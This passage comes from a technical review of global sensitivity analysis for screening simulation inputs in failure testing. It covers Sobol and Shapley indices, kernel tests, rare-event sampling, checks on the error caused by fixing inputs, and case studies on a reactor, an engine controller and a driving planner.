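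Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2018), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, estimated these indices for a margin of the same kind but with inputs of unequal strength: 16 − *X*₁ + 6*X*₂ − 4*X*₃. A fourth input has no effect. All four are independent standard normals, and the failure probability is about 0.014. They used 600,000 runs and repeated the whole estimate 50 times. The averages are below, next to each input's exact share of the margin's variance:

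| Input | Share of the margin's variance | First-order index of the indicator | Total index of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.198 |
| *X*₂ | 0.679 | 0.258 | 0.940 |
| *X*₃ | 0.302 | 0.054 | 0.726 |
| *X*₄ | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Testers who fixed *X*₁ at a random value would miss about 20% of all failures on average, even though its 2% share of the margin's variance makes it look like a good candidate for fixing. The 20% follows from the relation between the indicator's total index and lost failures. The first-order index of *X*₁ was small and almost impossible to measure, since the standard deviation of the 50 estimates was about 1.6 times their mean. The estimates of its total index varied by only about 1%.

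So the total index worked as testers would want, but under favorable conditions. Each estimate used 600,000 runs, of which about 8,400 would have failed. At a minute per run on one machine, a single estimate would take more than a year.

In a second test, Lemaître and colleagues added 7 to the Ishigami function and counted negative values as failures. Failures occupied about 0.6% of the input space, in six separate regions. The first-order indices of the three inputs were between 0.01 and 0.07, and the total indices were between 0.68 and 0.93. Lemaître and colleagues were disappointed that these results don't separate the inputs, but they are still good enough for deciding which inputs to drop, since they support keeping all three.

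They also tried a standard structural engineering method that needs far fewer runs. It searches for the single most probable failure point and treats the edge of the failure region there as flat. For the four-input margin, whose edge is flat, it took 39 runs and was almost exact. For the six regions, it converged on a meaningless point, estimated the failure probability at 0.54 and attributed all the importance to the second input. Testers rarely know beforehand which of these situations they are in.

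### Kernel tests and the ICSCREAM studies

With a hundred inputs and slow simulations, hundreds of thousands of runs are out of the question. Kernel tests can work with a single random sample of about a thousand. The best known uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether runs with similar values of an input also tend to have similar outcomes. Aimed at the failure event, it goes as follows:

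1. For every pair of runs, score how close the two values of the input are, from 1 for identical values down towards 0 for distant ones.
2. Score each pair's verdicts as 1 if they match and 0 if they differ.
3. Adjust both sets of scores so that each run's scores average zero, multiply the two scores for each pair, and average the products. The result is the HSIC estimate.
4. Shuffle the verdicts among the runs many times, and recalculate HSIC after each shuffle.
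5. Keep the input if fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original.

With a suitable way of scoring closeness, the true HSIC is zero only if the input and output are statistically independent. This is an advantage over first-order indices when the output is a margin. In a test with 1,000 runs of the Ishigami function, Raguet and Marrel found that HSIC clearly detected the third input, whose first-order index is zero. However, the second input seemed unimportant when measured by HSIC, although it explained 29% of the variance on its own.

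HSIC loses this advantage when the output is a pass-or-fail verdict. It can detect an input that changes the spread of the margin without changing its average, but a verdict's distribution depends only on the probability of failure. If that probability is the same at every value of an input, the verdict is independent of the input, and both HSIC and the first-order index are zero. Testing inputs one at a time with HSIC would therefore almost certainly miss the two arrival times, as regional sensitivity analysis does.

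Raguet and Marrel also suggest replacing the pass/fail verdict with a score that falls gradually with distance from the critical range, so that near misses contribute information. In their tests this often made the estimates less variable, but they could not tell whether the estimates had improved or had moved towards an ordinary analysis of the whole output. In the counterexample, near misses would be misleading because the passing runs closest to failure are those with a low *x*₁. The gradual score would make *x*₁ look important and add no information about the block.

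Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon (2021), in *The ICSCREAM methodology*, used kernel tests as the first stage of a search for dangerous conditions. Their two studies simulated accidents in which a pressurised water reactor loses coolant through a broken pipe. The first had 96 uncertain inputs and 889 runs, and the second had 97 inputs and 1,000 runs. A run counted as critical if its peak fuel cladding temperature was in the hottest tenth, above roughly 672°C. This gave them about 90 critical runs in the first study and 100 in the second, far more than they would have had if the failure were rare.

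They tested each input against both the temperature and the critical event, and selected a little over twenty inputs in each study. In the first study, testing against the event added two inputs to those found with the temperature. They then fitted a Gaussian process and used it to map the probability of a critical run. Fitting the model to all 97 inputs at once often failed, but with screening it explained about 80% of the variance in temperature.

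The map for the first study showed a strong interaction between break size and the time the pumps stopped. The worst combination, a break of 3.57 inches and a stopping time of about 908 seconds, had a 55% chance of a critical run. Both values are in the middle of their ranges, so testers who fixed the break at its largest size, assuming that was the most dangerous, would have chosen the wrong value.

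The inputs that ICSCREAM leaves out of the model still vary in the simulations. The model treats their effects as noise, so any critical runs they cause remain in the data. In the second study, the tests detected only two of the ten inputs that defined the accident scenario, but Marrel and colleagues kept all ten in the model as a precaution. The finished map showed no significant effect for the other eight. This only weakly confirms the test results, since the map came from the same 1,000 runs.

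The team warns in an appendix that an input with little overall effect might still change the probability of a critical run in combination with one of the scenario inputs. With too small a sample, the tests would miss this effect and the map would be wrong. They leave detecting such errors to future work. They aimed to find conditions under which a high temperature is likely, and they state that this was not a worst-case analysis.

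### Shapley effects for correlated inputs

For correlated inputs, such as wind and waves, Il Idrissi and colleagues propose target Shapley effects. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To apply it to the failure indicator:

1. Put the inputs in some order.
2. Add them one at a time to the set of known inputs, and record how much more of the indicator's variance the set explains each time.
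3. Average each input's contributions over all possible orders.

The effects are never negative and always add up to 1, whether or not the inputs are correlated. With three independent inputs, each input's effect is its first-order index plus half of each of its two-way interaction indices and a third of the three-way index. In the counterexample, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ each have an effect of one third.

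A share of one third divides responsibility fairly, but it understates how many failures testers lose by fixing an input. Fixing *x*₂ alone at a random value loses 95% of them on average. The more inputs a failure depends on, the smaller each one's share becomes. If ten inputs all had to be in narrow bands, each would have an effect of 0.1, although fixing any one of them could hide the entire region.

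Correlation can also make an irrelevant input look important. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, note that an input that does not affect the system may have a positive Shapley effect because it is correlated with one that does. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, avoid this by calculating one index for an input's influence through the system alone and another for its influence including correlations. The first may be more useful to testers, who want to know whether the system responds to an input.

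The basic algorithm of Il Idrissi and colleagues needs many runs because the number of possible orderings of the inputs grows quickly as inputs are added. Six inputs have 720 orderings, and even with modest samples of 100 outer and 10 inner draws, the method needs about 3.6 million runs. Another version needs fewer runs because it reuses one existing sample, approximating the extra draws with the nearest runs already in it.

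### Where the failing runs come from

All of these methods need failing runs, and random sampling is a slow way to get them. According to Monteiro and colleagues, estimating a failure probability of one in a thousand to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 runs, and a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The block in the counterexample would take about 800,000 runs.

Rare-event sampling reaches failures sooner by approaching them in stages. One version, adaptive importance sampling, works as follows:

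1. Run a random sample and keep, for example, the tenth with the lowest margins.
2. Fit a probability distribution to those scenarios and draw new ones from it.
3. Keep the lowest tenth of the new runs, and repeat until the lowest runs are failures.

If the margin falls steadily towards a failure region, each stage makes the region about ten times easier to hit. Four stages of 1,000 runs may then be enough to reach failures whose probability is 1 in 10,000.

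The failing runs that this produces can also supply the sensitivity indices, without any more simulation. The calculation, in the form given by Monteiro and colleagues, compares how densely the failing runs and ordinary scenarios cover the values of a group of inputs. If the failing runs are *C* times as dense, averaged over the failing runs, and *p* is the failure probability, then the group explains this share of the indicator's variance:

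*p* (*C* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

In the counterexample, failing runs occupy one twentieth of the range of *x*₂, so *C* is 20. Multiplying 19 by 0.000125 gives a first-order index of 0.0024. The total index of *x*₂ comes from treating all the other inputs as a group. In the part of that group's range where failures occur, they are 400 times as dense as ordinary scenarios, so the group alone explains 0.05 of the variance. The remaining 0.95 involves *x*₂ and is its total index.

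A first-order index requires only the density of a single input, which the analyst can estimate from a histogram or a smoothed version of one. A total index requires the joint density of all the other inputs, which has five dimensions for the uncrewed vessel and 96 for the larger of the reactor studies. Ehre and colleagues say that this restricts total indices to problems with few inputs. A rare-event search therefore provides only the first-order indices with almost no extra computation, and the testers would have dropped *x*₂ if they had relied on them.

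Monteiro and colleagues tried to extend the calculation to many correlated inputs by using better density estimates. They tested it on a weighted sum of 30 correlated normal inputs with a failure probability of about 0.001. The indices for three groups of inputs stabilized after about 5,000 to 6,000 failing runs. It would take five or six million runs to produce that many failures by random sampling. With 5,000 failing runs, they estimated most of the Shapley effects fairly well.

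A more realistic test, with a ten-input model of how fast a forest fire spreads, went less well. Failures had a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the team used 5,400 failing runs. Three density estimators agreed on the Shapley effects, but all fell short of the reference values. Monteiro and colleagues suspect either that the estimators shared an error or that their random selection of 200 orders was a poor one. Agreement between estimators is not enough to show that the indices are right. The error bound they supply is not enough either, because it covers only the distance between an estimate and its own average, and the density estimates may bias both.

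### Failure regions that no run has reached

If a sample contains no failing runs, the estimated variance of the indicator is zero, so its Sobol indices are undefined (zero divided by zero). This would happen in more than half of all 1,000-pair Sobol studies of the counterexample. This is better than ordinary screening in one respect, because the analyst gets an undefined result instead of a small index that could be mistaken for a valid answer.

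Rare-event sampling would not help in that case, because its stages work only when runs with lower margins are closer to the failure. Outside the block, the margin depends only on *x*₁, so each stage keeps the runs with the lowest *x*₁ and leaves *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ spread over their ranges. The margin falls towards 0.2 and stops there. Until a run lands in the block, each new run has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of landing there, the same as a run chosen at random.

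Screening is more misleading when there are several failure regions and the sample contains only some of them. Suppose the system in the counterexample also fails whenever *x*₅ is above 0.98. This second region fills 2% of the space, so a few hundred random runs would almost certainly find it. If none of those runs lands in the block, the estimated total index is zero for every input except *x*₅. The testers would then fix the other five inputs, map the edge at 0.98 very accurately, and never find the block.

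A much larger sample would include some failures from the block but might not change the decision. The exact total index of *x*₂ for the indicator is now 0.006, down from 0.95, because the block accounts for only 0.6% of all failures. A cut-off of 0.01 would remove *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ again. **Targeting stops passing runs from diluting the indices, but a large failure region can still lower the indices of parameters that matter mainly in a small one.** Testers can prevent this by sorting failures into kinds and calculating separate indices for each, if they have seen at least a few failures of every kind.

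That condition makes it circular to use these indices to support a completeness claim. The testers want to know which inputs they can leave out of a search for unknown failures, but the indices describe only known failures. For instance, the method of Monteiro and colleagues starts from a set of failing runs that an earlier analysis produced. Its error estimates come from reshuffling the same set, so they cannot reveal that a region is missing from it.

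The circularity does no harm when testers want to map a failure they have already found. In the original counterexample, a few failing runs would be enough to suggest that only *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ matter for the block. The testers could then fix *x*₁, *x*₅ and *x*₆ and trace the block's edges in three dimensions instead of six, while still varying all six inputs to search for other failures.

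## Experiments on the error caused by fixing inputs, and ways to check the decision

Screening predicts that fixing certain parameters will hardly change the results. Analysts can test that prediction by comparing the model's outputs when those parameters are free with its outputs when they are fixed. *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing with an adaptive uncertainty-based approach* (Wang, Guillaume and colleagues, 2022) reports that few environmental modellers do this and that they commonly presume the effect is negligible. Wang and colleagues measured the effect using a function whose answers are known.

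### Fixing nine inputs out of 21

The function is a 21-input version of the one that Sobol' and colleagues used, which multiplies one term for each input. Each term is

(|4*x* − 2| + *a*) / (1 + *a*)

where *x* runs from 0 to 1 and *a* is a constant that sets how much the input matters. Every term averages 1, and the larger *a* is, the less the term moves away from 1:

| Inputs | Values of *a* | Largest swing of a term around 1 |
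|---|---|---|
| 4 strong | 0 to 0.09 | 100% |
| 7 moderate | 2 to 3.15 | 33% |
| 4 weak | 8 to 16 | 11% |
| 6 negligible | 70 to 99 | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues defined the error as the average absolute difference between the outputs with the inputs fixed and free, divided by the average output. They set a limit of 5% and proceeded as follows:

1. Screen the inputs and rank them. Resample the results to see which parts of the ranking are firm, and put inputs whose order is unclear into one group.
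2. Fix the least important group and measure the error on a separate sample.
3. Add the next group and measure again.
4. If a group pushes the error over the limit, do more screening runs to split it, and try again.

After 40 Morris trajectories (880 runs), the bottom group held six inputs and the next held four. Fixing the six gave an error of at most about 1.8%, and fixing all ten gave up to 7.8%. After 80 trajectories (1,760 runs), the group of four had split into three inputs and one. Fixing nine inputs, the six plus those three, gave an error of between 4.5% and 6%, which might still have exceeded the limit. Wang and colleagues then raised the limit to 6% instead of doing more runs. That is reasonable if a model's users can accept slightly larger errors, but testers who claim completeness cannot.

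The Morris method chose the same nine inputs as a Sobol study with 18,400 runs, using less than a tenth as many runs. The usual cut-off, which fixes every input with a total index below 1%, did worse than either method. It would have fixed ten inputs, with an error of 7.7%.

The tenth input has *a* = 8 and a total index of about 0.006, comfortably below the cut-off. But the index is a share of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so even an input that accounts for 1% of the variance typically moves the output by about a tenth of the output's standard deviation. That may be more than the user can accept.

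The result also depended on how Wang and colleagues measured error. If they had used the correlation between the outputs with and without inputs fixed, they would have fixed twelve inputs, even though the average absolute error was nearly 20% by then. Correlation doesn't change when an error multiplies every output by the same amount.

### The effect of the fixed value

Those results all come from fixing the inputs at 0.25, where each term equals its average of 1. This is the best choice for this function, but an analyst with an unfamiliar simulator would not know which value is best. When Wang and colleagues fixed the six negligible inputs at 0 or 0.5 instead, the error rose from at most 1.8% to as much as 7.4%, which exceeded even the relaxed limit.

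In the formula, fixing the six inputs at 0 puts each of their terms at the top of its range, between 1% and 1.4% above its average. Multiplying the terms together raises every output by about 7.4%, even though the joint total index of all six inputs is only about 0.0004. Many of the small errors would have cancelled if the analyst had fixed each input at its own random value.

Testers may well choose fixed values whose errors all go in the same direction, without noticing. They might naturally hold dropped conditions at clear visibility, no current and the shortest sensor delay, and each of those choices probably makes the encounter a little safer. If each adds two metres to the closest distance, a team that fixes six such conditions will overstate every margin by 12 metres compared with the opposite settings. Wang and colleagues suggest evaluating the error at the fixed values that make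 it largest, which is more conservative than using nominal or average values.

In a two-input example from the same paper, fixing one input barely changes the mean output but removes a whole class of outcomes. The function is (½*x*₁ + *x*₂)², with both inputs between 0 and 1. Fixing *x*₁ at 0.5 lowers the mean only from 0.67 to about 0.65, but it raises the lowest possible output from 0 to 0.0625. If a failure is any output below 0.05, exactly 5% of the full space fails and none of the reduced space does. The example shows the risk of judging a fixed value by its effect on the mean. It is not a case of screening going wrong, because *x*₁ has a total index of 0.22 and screening would not have dropped it.

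### How the screening methods compare

The g-function is smooth almost everywhere, and its sensitivity indices can be calculated exactly. Gan, Duan and colleagues (2014), in *A comprehensive evaluation of various sensitivity analysis methods*, tested ten methods on a less tidy case, a river model with 13 adjustable parameters applied to a basin in West Virginia. The Morris method was the most efficient, identifying the important parameters in 280 runs. Three methods based on fitted models needed about 400 to 600 runs, and estimating Sobol indices took 1,050.

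However, Gan and colleagues also found the Morris method the least robust, because its results changed with the number of trajectories and grid levels. Five trajectories were too few, and grids with four or eight levels gave inconsistent results even with more trajectories. They recommend at least 20 trajectories and 16 or 32 levels. Many studies use four levels, and Wang and colleagues did so successfully on the g-function. Given Gan's results, success on one model is weak evidence that the same settings will work on another.

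Some methods failed to identify important parameters. Ranking parameters by their correlation with the output classified the capacity of the upper soil layer as unimportant, although most other methods put it among the five most important. A Gaussian process method classified three of those five as unimportant.

The correct answer in this experiment was largely the methods' own consensus, checked for physical plausibility, so a parameter that they all missed would have counted as correctly dropped. A single badly predicted flood would also have contributed very little to the output, which was the average error in daily river flow over nearly 20 years.

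Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, distinguish three results that can stabilize as the number of runs increases: the values of the indices, the ranking of the inputs, and the division of inputs into important and unimportant. In three river models with 5, 13 and 50 parameters, they found that the ranking and the division could stabilize before the values did. The number of runs needed differed from case to case, and they advise against fixed rules for sample size.

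Their test of whether the division has settled is too loose for failure testing. They resample the existing runs many times and require the 95% confidence interval of every input with an index below 0.05 to be less than 0.05 wide. A width of 0.05 is five times the common cut-off of 0.01. If no run landed in the block of the six-input counterexample, resampling would give *x*₂ a confidence interval of zero width, and the study would appear to have settled perfectly.

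Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, report how often methods make the wrong decision. They generated 512 test functions at random, with 3 to 15 inputs and various interactions, and gave each method between 40 and 1,600 runs. An input counted as important if its reference total index was above the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.01, three of the methods did as follows:

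| Method | Unimportant inputs kept | Important inputs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a polynomial and calculate total indices from it | 7% | 7% |
| Count empty cells in a grid over the scatterplot of input against output | 91% | 1% |
| Compare output distributions across slices of the input's range | 100% | 0% |

The last method never dropped an important input because it kept every input, which leaves the search as large as before. Of the three methods, only the polynomial shrank the search much. But if the errors were independent, a 7% miss rate would mean about a 30% chance of dropping at least one important input in a model that has five.

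Some of these misses involve inputs barely above the cut-off. On an eight-input g-function, the polynomial typically missed one of the four important inputs, almost certainly the fourth, whose total index is 0.0105. Such a mistake hardly affects average prediction.

The estimated indices depend on the choice of runs as well as on the formula. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) tests several designs on a function with 20 inputs, including 12 weak ones that it added. Two of the designs only spread their points evenly, and they badly underestimated the total index of the first input. With designs that also change one input at a time, the negligible inputs fell below the threshold in most repetitions.

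### What these experiments score

These comparisons measure how accurately methods estimate total indices, rank inputs, or sort them around a cut-off. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) averages the absolute error of the estimated indices over all inputs, influential or not. It also points out that many benchmarks use functions with only a few inputs, such as the three-input Ishigami function.

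In the 2025 comparison on the metal-strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim rounded every index to two decimal places before adding up the errors. By that measure, fitting a statistical model first was the most accurate approach until tens of thousands of runs were available. In the six-input counterexample, though, *x*₂ has a total index of 0.0024, which rounds to zero. A method that found no effect of *x*₂ would therefore have zero error for that input.

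The same would happen with Lo Piano and colleagues' scoring. At a cut-off of 0.01, only *x*₁ counts as important, so a method that kept *x*₁ and dropped the three inputs that cause every failure would have no false alarms and no misses. Woods and Lewis score the share of active inputs that each method finds. But they treat six inputs with small linear effects as inactive in one of their two 20-input functions, so dropping those also counts as a success.

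None of these scores measures the recall of failures. De Gelder and Op den Camp did measure it, but for scenarios simplified by judgement instead of screening. A benchmark for failure testing would need functions whose failure regions have known positions and sizes. Testers would screen each function, fix the dropped inputs, search over the remaining ones, and count the failure regions that the search missed.

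Wang and colleagues recognise that average error suits some purposes better than others. For rare, extreme outcomes, they recommend measuring the change in the probability of failure or in the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. *sensobol* (2021), which describes software for computing Sobol indices, notes that variance may be a poor summary when outputs are highly skewed or form several clusters. But the probability of failure can stay the same when fixing a parameter removes one set of failures and adds another, so testers also need to compare individual scenarios.

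### Redrawing the dropped parameters

The most direct check after screening looks for changed verdicts:

1. Choose values for the kept parameters at random.
2. Run the scenario with the dropped parameters at their fixed values.
3. Run it again with new random values for all the dropped parameters.
4. Note whether the verdict changed, and in which direction.
5. Repeat with a fresh scenario.

A change from pass to failure is a hidden failure, and a single one disproves a claim that there are none. A change from failure to pass means that a failure in the reduced space does not occur under some other conditions.

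The testers should redraw the dropped parameters together. Suppose they have fixed *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ at 0.5 in the counterexample. If they redraw only *x*₂, the other two stay outside the failing band, so the verdict cannot change however many pairs they run. Redrawing all three gives the new point some chance of landing in the block.

If no verdict changes, the number of pairs limits how common changes can be. If a random pair changes verdict with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent pairs all stay unchanged is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. If *q* were any larger, a run of *n* unchanged pairs would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The testers can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that *q* is at most 3/*n*:

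| Pairs with no change | Upper limit on the probability of a change | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 4 days |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 6 weeks |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 11 years |

This calculation works for a margin of any shape, including outputs that jump, and the number of pairs it needs does not grow with the number of parameters. Unlike a small total index of the margin, it directly gives an upper limit on the share of scenarios in which the reduced model gives the wrong verdict.

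**The limit applies only to the volume of the hidden failures, so it does not rule them out.** With 3,000 unchanged pairs, up to one scenario in 1,000 could still have a different verdict, which is 1,000 combinations on the six-parameter grid of a million. The counterexample has hidden failures in one scenario in 8,000, and it would pass this check 69% of the time. A failure region filling a millionth of the space would go undetected 99.7% of the time.

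Whether 0.001 is small also depends on how common failures are. If 1% of the full space fails, hidden failures could make up as much as a tenth of all failures. But if the mapped failures fill only a ten-thousandth of the space, the hidden ones could outnumber them tenfold. "Volume" here means probability under the distribution from which the testers drew their scenarios. If fog appears in 1% of the simulated encounters but 10% of the real ones, a hidden failure in fog would be about ten times as common at sea as in the simulation.

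Unlike ordinary random testing, the check measures the effect of fixing the parameters. It is no better than random testing at finding a failure that earlier runs gave no sign of, because the second run of each pair is a random scenario from the full space. If the testers already have a reliable map of the reduced space, they can skip the first run of each pair and compare the second with the map's prediction. This halves the simulation time, but some disagreements may then come from errors in the map.

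Reusing old runs is riskier. The testers dropped these parameters because the screening runs showed little effect, so using the same runs as a check would bias it in favour of that decision. A Sobol study also changes only one parameter in each pair of runs. Many such studies use quasi-random points, which are spread evenly rather than drawn independently, so the 3/*n* formula does not apply to them. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022) use points of this kind to estimate total indices in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*. They found that designs did better when they tried more new values than when they made more comparisons among the same ones. That helps in estimating an index, but the check needs fresh, independent pairs.

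### Testing near the mapped boundary

Most runs in randomly chosen pairs are of scenarios where a small effect cannot change the verdict. In the earlier motorboat calculation, fixing visibility typically shifted the closest distance by about four metres. A shift of that size cannot turn a 60-metre margin into a failure, but it can easily reverse the verdict on a scenario that passes by two metres.

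The testers can therefore use their map to choose scenarios near the edge and redraw the dropped parameters there. Suppose 5% of the scenarios have a predicted margin within ten metres of zero, so that only about 150 of 3,000 random pairs would fall in that band. If the testers instead placed all 3,000 pairs in the band and saw no changes, they could put an upper bound of 0.001 on the fraction of the band where changes occur, which is 0.00005 of the whole space.

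More often, some verdicts will change. The shifts in margin then show how far the edge moves when the dropped conditions vary, so the testers can draw it as a band instead of a line. They might also treat every scenario in that band as unsafe. The band resembles the allowance from a slope bound, but shifts larger than any in the sample could exist.

Edge testing cannot be used where the map has no edge, as in the counterexample, where the lowest margin in the reduced space is 0.2. The motorboat that approaches through the radar's blind sector poses the same problem, because at ten kilometres of visibility the vessel may pass it with plenty of room. Some of the pairs should therefore be far from the edge, in scenarios that the map marks as comfortably safe.

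### Comparing output distributions

Another check compares the whole distribution of outputs. Sarrazin and colleagues run one sample with every input free and another with the dropped inputs fixed, then measure the largest gap between the two distributions, as regional sensitivity analysis does for the inputs of failing and passing runs. They repeat this with the dropped inputs fixed at several values and keep the largest gap. If it is larger than chance would explain, the dropped inputs still matter.

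Trying several fixed values addresses the problem that Wang and colleagues found with the g-function. They also report that Sarrazin and colleagues found the test stricter than the common cut-off of 0.01.

The test is insensitive to rare failures, however. Sarrazin and colleagues set its significance level at 0.001 so that inputs with a very small influence would count as unimportant. With 1,000 runs in each sample, the test then detects only gaps above about 0.087. If fixing the inputs hid a set of failures that fill 1% of the space, the gap would be only about 0.01, and detecting it would take roughly 76,000 runs in each sample. Detecting the block in the counterexample would take nearly 500 million runs in each sample, whereas about 24,000 random runs would probably hit it.

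Plischke and Borgonovo suggest dividing an existing sample by the value of one input and checking whether the distribution of outputs differs between the parts. This needs no new runs and works even when the inputs are correlated. On the Ishigami function, such a measure gave the third input a score of 0.21, against 0.015 for a dummy input, whose score should be zero. An effect much smaller than 0.015 would therefore have been indistinguishable from estimation error.

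Fixing an input can change verdicts even when it leaves the distribution of outputs the same, and even in an unlimited sample. Lo Piano and colleagues (2026) give the example of adding two inputs between 0 and 1 and keeping only the part after the decimal point. Each input has a total index of 1, but fixing either one leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

Something similar could happen with a rotating radar. Let one input be the antenna's starting angle and the other the moment the motorboat comes into range, both as fractions of a turn. Suppose the vessel fails when their sum, ignoring whole turns, is below 0.01, because the beam has just gone past. At any starting angle, 1% of arrival times lead to failure, so the testers could fix the angle and find no change in the distribution. But their search would then cover only the small part of the failures that occurs at that angle. In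 a paired check, about 2% of the verdicts would change, and 300 pairs would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one change.

### Letting dropped parameters vary during the search

Testers can avoid choosing fixed values for the dropped parameters by giving them new random values in every run and leaving them out of the statistical model that guides the search. Wang and colleagues list this among the common ways to handle unimportant inputs, and the ICSCREAM studies of reactor accidents did much the same. The model still includes only the kept parameters, so the main benefit of screening remains.

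Each run then helps to locate the edge and also samples the dropped conditions. The result is a map of how likely a failure is at each combination of the kept parameters, instead of a sharp line that holds only for one visibility and one current.

Letting the dropped parameters vary between runs makes the map noisier. If they typically shift the margin by four metres, estimating the average margin at one point to within about a metre takes around 16 runs. The whole search usually needs fewer runs than this suggests, because the model also uses results from neighbouring points. But if the noise is much larger in some places than in others, a model that assumes equal noise everywhere will misjudge the risk.

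Varying the screened-out inputs requires no additional runs, but it is a weak way to find hidden failures. If the testers in the counterexample keep only *x*₁ and use 500 runs to map it, they have a 6% chance of finding the block when the other inputs vary and no chance when those inputs are fixed at 0.5.

The testers also have to recognise the failure when it appears. A single failing run among hundreds of passes at similar values of *x*₁ looks like noise, and the model may smooth it away. The testers should record every parameter's value in each run, including the dropped ones, so that they can repeat any unexpected failure exactly and then vary the dropped parameters around it.

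## How screening has been used in testing controllers, vehicles and military systems

Engineers have used screening to tune vehicle software, simplify sensor models and decide what to vary in a test, but seldom as the first stage of a search for failures. The studies in this section often measured how much faster or more accurate the models became. None searched the same system with and without the dropped inputs and counted the failures that the smaller search missed. The closest comparison is an early study of an engine controller, where earlier tests had fixed six settings by convention and missed a failure.

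### An engine controller with eight inputs

A supercharger raises the air pressure in an engine, and a flap regulates that pressure by letting some of the air bypass the supercharger. In *MiL Testing of Highly Configurable Continuous Controllers* (2014), Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues tested the software that positions the flap. Their model of the controller and flap had 443 blocks, and each run took about 31 seconds to compute.

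In each test, the flap has to settle at one position and then move to another. These positions are two of the eight inputs. The other six are calibration settings, which engineers choose to suit the hardware. They determine, for example, how strongly the controller reacts when the flap is in the wrong place. The flap has to settle where it should (stability), avoid overshooting (smoothness) and arrive quickly (responsiveness). Each requirement has its own score, and a higher score is worse.

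Matinnejad and colleagues screened the inputs with the Morris method, using 20 starting points and a step of 0.556, the usual choice for a ten-level grid. With eight inputs, this takes 180 runs (20 × 9), or about an hour and a half. They repeated the screening ten times and got consistent results. Four inputs mattered for stability (the two positions and two of the settings), and three mattered for each of the other requirements.

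Matinnejad and colleagues used screening to decide where to concentrate the exploration, without removing any part of the space. They next spread 1,000 test points as far apart as possible. Screening changed only how they measured the distance between points, by leaving out the unimportant inputs, which could be fixed or take any value. They then divided the space into blocks with similar scores, picked the block with the worst average and searched it by hill climbing, which repeatedly nudges the worst scenario found so far and keeps any change that makes it worse. As they describe the algorithm, it nudges all eight inputs.

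The measured benefit was in predicting the score without running the simulator, using a polynomial fitted within the chosen block. For smoothness and responsiveness, the polynomials were significantly more accurate when the exploration had concentrated on the important inputs than when it had covered all eight evenly. For stability there was no significant difference, and even the best polynomial was wrong by about 17% on average, compared with 1% to 3% for smoothness and responsiveness.

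With the polynomials, the hill climbing also found slow responses about eight times faster, and the typical worst overshoot it found rose from 22.3% to 23.4%. The increase matters because even a slight excess makes the flap hit other parts and damages them over time. But both versions searched the same block, so this comparison measures the value of the polynomials, not of the screening.

Earlier tests of the same controller had held the six settings at the values planned for later tests on real hardware. Varying them gave considerably worse results:

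| Worst result found | Manual tests | Search with settings fixed | Search with settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation after settling | none | none | 2.2% |
| Overshoot or undershoot | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Response time | 50 ms | 80 ms | 170 ms |

The stability violation in the first row is the most important result for failure testing, because neither of the earlier methods had detected any sign of it. In one exploration, the worst block for stability had a final position below 0.43 and a fifth setting in the upper part of its range. Screening had kept the fifth setting in the search, although it had previously been fixed by convention.

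Here, screening helped the testers cope with a larger space after they decided to stop fixing the settings. It is less clear whether they would still have found the violation if they had fixed the four settings that seemed unimportant for stability. The violation might have depended on particular values of one of them. Matinnejad and colleagues did not test this directly by repeating the search with those four held constant.

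### Tuning a motion planner

In *Dimensionality reduction and identification of valid parameter bounds for the efficient calibration* (2019), Fraikin, Funk and colleagues from BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology screened eight settings in the path-planning software of a Level 3 driving function. Such a function drives the car under limited conditions but may ask the driver to take over. The output was a comfort score based on the car's speed and how much it weaved within its lane. The team repeated the analysis for six manoeuvres.

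The results varied between manoeuvres. The fourth setting scored zero in five of them but was the most influential in the sixth, a lane change on a highway. Accelerating, braking and overtaking each depended on a single setting. Fraikin and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the planner, which handles steering separately from speed. A team that screened the settings during braking and applied the result to lane changes would have held the fourth setting constant where it mattered most.

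Their scoring method also always drops at least one setting, even if all eight matter. They measured each setting's distance from the origin of the Morris plot, rescaled the distances so that the largest became 1 and the smallest became 0, and dropped every setting that scored below 0.01. In the highway lane change, the weakest setting scored 0 and the next weakest 0.449, so they dropped only the weakest. Because the rescaling always gives the weakest setting a 0, that score doesn't show whether it had any effect.

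Fraikin and colleagues checked the screening for one manoeuvre, following a curvy road, with a Sobol study of 16,400 runs. The two settings they had dropped each had a total index of 0.061, well above the usual cut-off of 0.01, but they judged this small enough to justify dropping them. That may be reasonable for comfort tuning, although fixing just one of the settings at a random value would produce an average squared error of about 12% of the output variance.

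It is unclear why the two methods disagreed. The formula used for the total index gives exactly zero for a setting that never changes the output of a repeatable simulator. Either the two settings had effects that did not show in the rescaled Morris scores, or the simulation contained some randomness. Running the simulation twice with identical inputs would show which explanation is correct.

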